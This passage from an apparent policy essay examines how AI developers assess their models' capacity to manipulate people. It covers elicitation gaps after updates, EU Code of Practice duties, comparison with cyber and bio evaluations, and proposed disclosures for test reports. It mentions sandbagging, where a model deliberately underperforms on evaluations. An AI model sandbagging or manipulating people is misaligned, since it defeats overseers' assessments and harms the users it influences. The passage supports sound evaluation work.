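Updates to a model create another gap. Under the 2026 version of the framework, a later version of a model gets a new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, which the company judges partly by general benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not detect changes in manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that most automated tests of rational persuasion tracked general capability, but two of the three reliable manipulation tests did not. Refusals may explain some of this. But new post-training alone apparently made GPT-4o more persuasive, so an update can make a model more persuasive without making it much more capable in general.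 A short persuasion test after each update would be a better trigger for a full assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the 14 pages cover the assessment against the critical level, and less than one covers elicitation. The chapter on biological and other weapons has a separate part on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed, but the chapter on manipulation does not. The report's tests of safeguards against misuse cover cybersecurity and weapons but have no part for manipulation. This makes the assessment of what the model can do more important, along with the elicitation behind it.

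### What the European Code of Practice requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage. They also agree to use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, including through sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. The Code mentions further training as one such method. A company would therefore struggle to show that it had done enough if it tested manipulation only with a well-written prompt when a criminal group could afford to train the model on successful conversations.

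A test must measure what caused its result (internal validity), the result must hold outside the test (external validity), and others must be able to repeat the test (reproducibility). METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example safety framework that a company might adopt. It includes standards for qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources, and suitable and rigorous evaluations, and provides for independent outside assessors after release.

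These duties apply to all four systemic risks in the Code, but external validity is hardest to achieve for manipulation. The Code's description of this risk stresses repeated exchanges and people who do not realise they are being influenced, which are the conditions that ethics committees restrict most. The Code does not prescribe an experiment or set a numerical limit for manipulation, so each company has to choose its own tests and decide how much influence is too much.

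A company could train a helpful-only model to persuade and test it on harmless topics, which would almost completely meet its elicitation duties without endangering anyone. But these tests cannot meet the requirement for external validity. The company should tell the regulator which conditions it could not test and add safeguards for them, rather than treat a low score as proof that no safeguards are needed.

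### Why biology and cybersecurity are easier to test

Google DeepMind and xAI also assess whether their models could help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In those areas, evaluators can often replace the dangerous part of a test with something harmless that responds in much the same way.

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability on computer systems built for the purpose. Software with a particular flaw is vulnerable to the same attack whether it belongs to a hospital or a research team, and no one is hurt if the attack succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google DeepMind's 12 hard hacking challenges, which took it past the alert threshold. The company then used 13 challenges that were more realistic and simulated whole attacks. The model completed none of them, so the company concluded that it was still below the critical level.

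Evaluators of manipulation cannot raise the difficulty like this. When a model does well in a study with a $3 bonus, a more realistic test would put participants' savings at stake, and an ethics committee would not allow it.

Hacking tests can also measure a model's best performance instead of its average. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. A model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 200. In a study of people, a method that works 2 per cent of the time would barely change the average. Researchers also cannot return a volunteer to their original state and try again.

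For biological weapons, evaluators can test separate steps. Google DeepMind's multiple-choice questions cover information that is necessary but not sufficient to cause harm. A model that lacks this information cannot supply it to an attacker. The company also drew on a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices' performance on laboratory tasks with the help of language models and with the internet alone. Such a trial can use a harmless organism that requires similar techniques.

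No single skill is known to be necessary for manipulation, so a model can fail a test of one persuasive skill and still succeed by using another. Even finding out what the other person thinks may be unnecessary. In the game studied by Moore and colleagues, o3 asked people almost no questions and still won about half the time. Harmless substitutes are also less realistic in manipulation studies than in biology, where a safe microbe can grow in much the same way as a dangerous one. Risking a small bonus is a poor substitute for risking one's home or savings.

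Tests for weapons and hacking capabilities differ from manipulation tests in degree. Google DeepMind describes model evaluations for weapons as often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm, because laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. It also relies on expert judgement for its verdict on weapons. Hacking tests that involve only computers leave out the employees a real attacker might trick. But in both areas, evaluators who doubt a result can make the test more realistic, usually without having to harm anyone.

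### What a test report should disclose

Readers can judge an inability argument only if they know how the test could have missed the ability. A report should therefore disclose:

- **The model:** which version the evaluators tested, whether it had refusal training or filters, its full instructions and tools, and any persuasion training or selection among replies.
- **Attempts:** how often the model refused directly or indirectly, with the effect calculated both with and without those conversations.
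- **Targets:** how many people took part in each condition, where they came from and whom the researchers excluded. For simulated targets, it should name the model that played them and give any evidence that they respond as people do.
- **The setting:** what participants knew, what they could lose, how long they talked, when the researchers measured the effect and what the control group saw.
- **Results:** confidence intervals, the effect on the most susceptible participants as well as the average, and the highest rate of serious harm that a sample of that size could have missed.
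- **The verdict:** the size of effect that would have counted as dangerous, when the company chose it, and who decided that the model fell short of it.
- **Ethical limits:** what the researchers or their ethics committee changed or left out to protect participants.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives the sample sizes, the country, the type of control group and the ethics committee. Its text omits the conversation length, the bonus size and the alert threshold. Akbulut and colleagues later published detailed protocols and materials for their larger set of studies, so other researchers can repeat them.

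Publishing instructions that make a model manipulative could help people who want to misuse it. The risk seems small for the lists of tactics in existing studies, since models given a hidden goal achieved little more when the tactics were also named. A company that finds a much more effective prompt or training method can show it to the regulator and outside assessors and publish only the size of the effect.

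A claim about manipulation should cover only what was tested. For example, a company might truthfully write that, in ten-minute text conversations with British adults who knew they were in a study, its model raised the share who gave away a £3 bonus by at most 6 percentage points. That result would not support the broader claim that the model cannot manipulate people.
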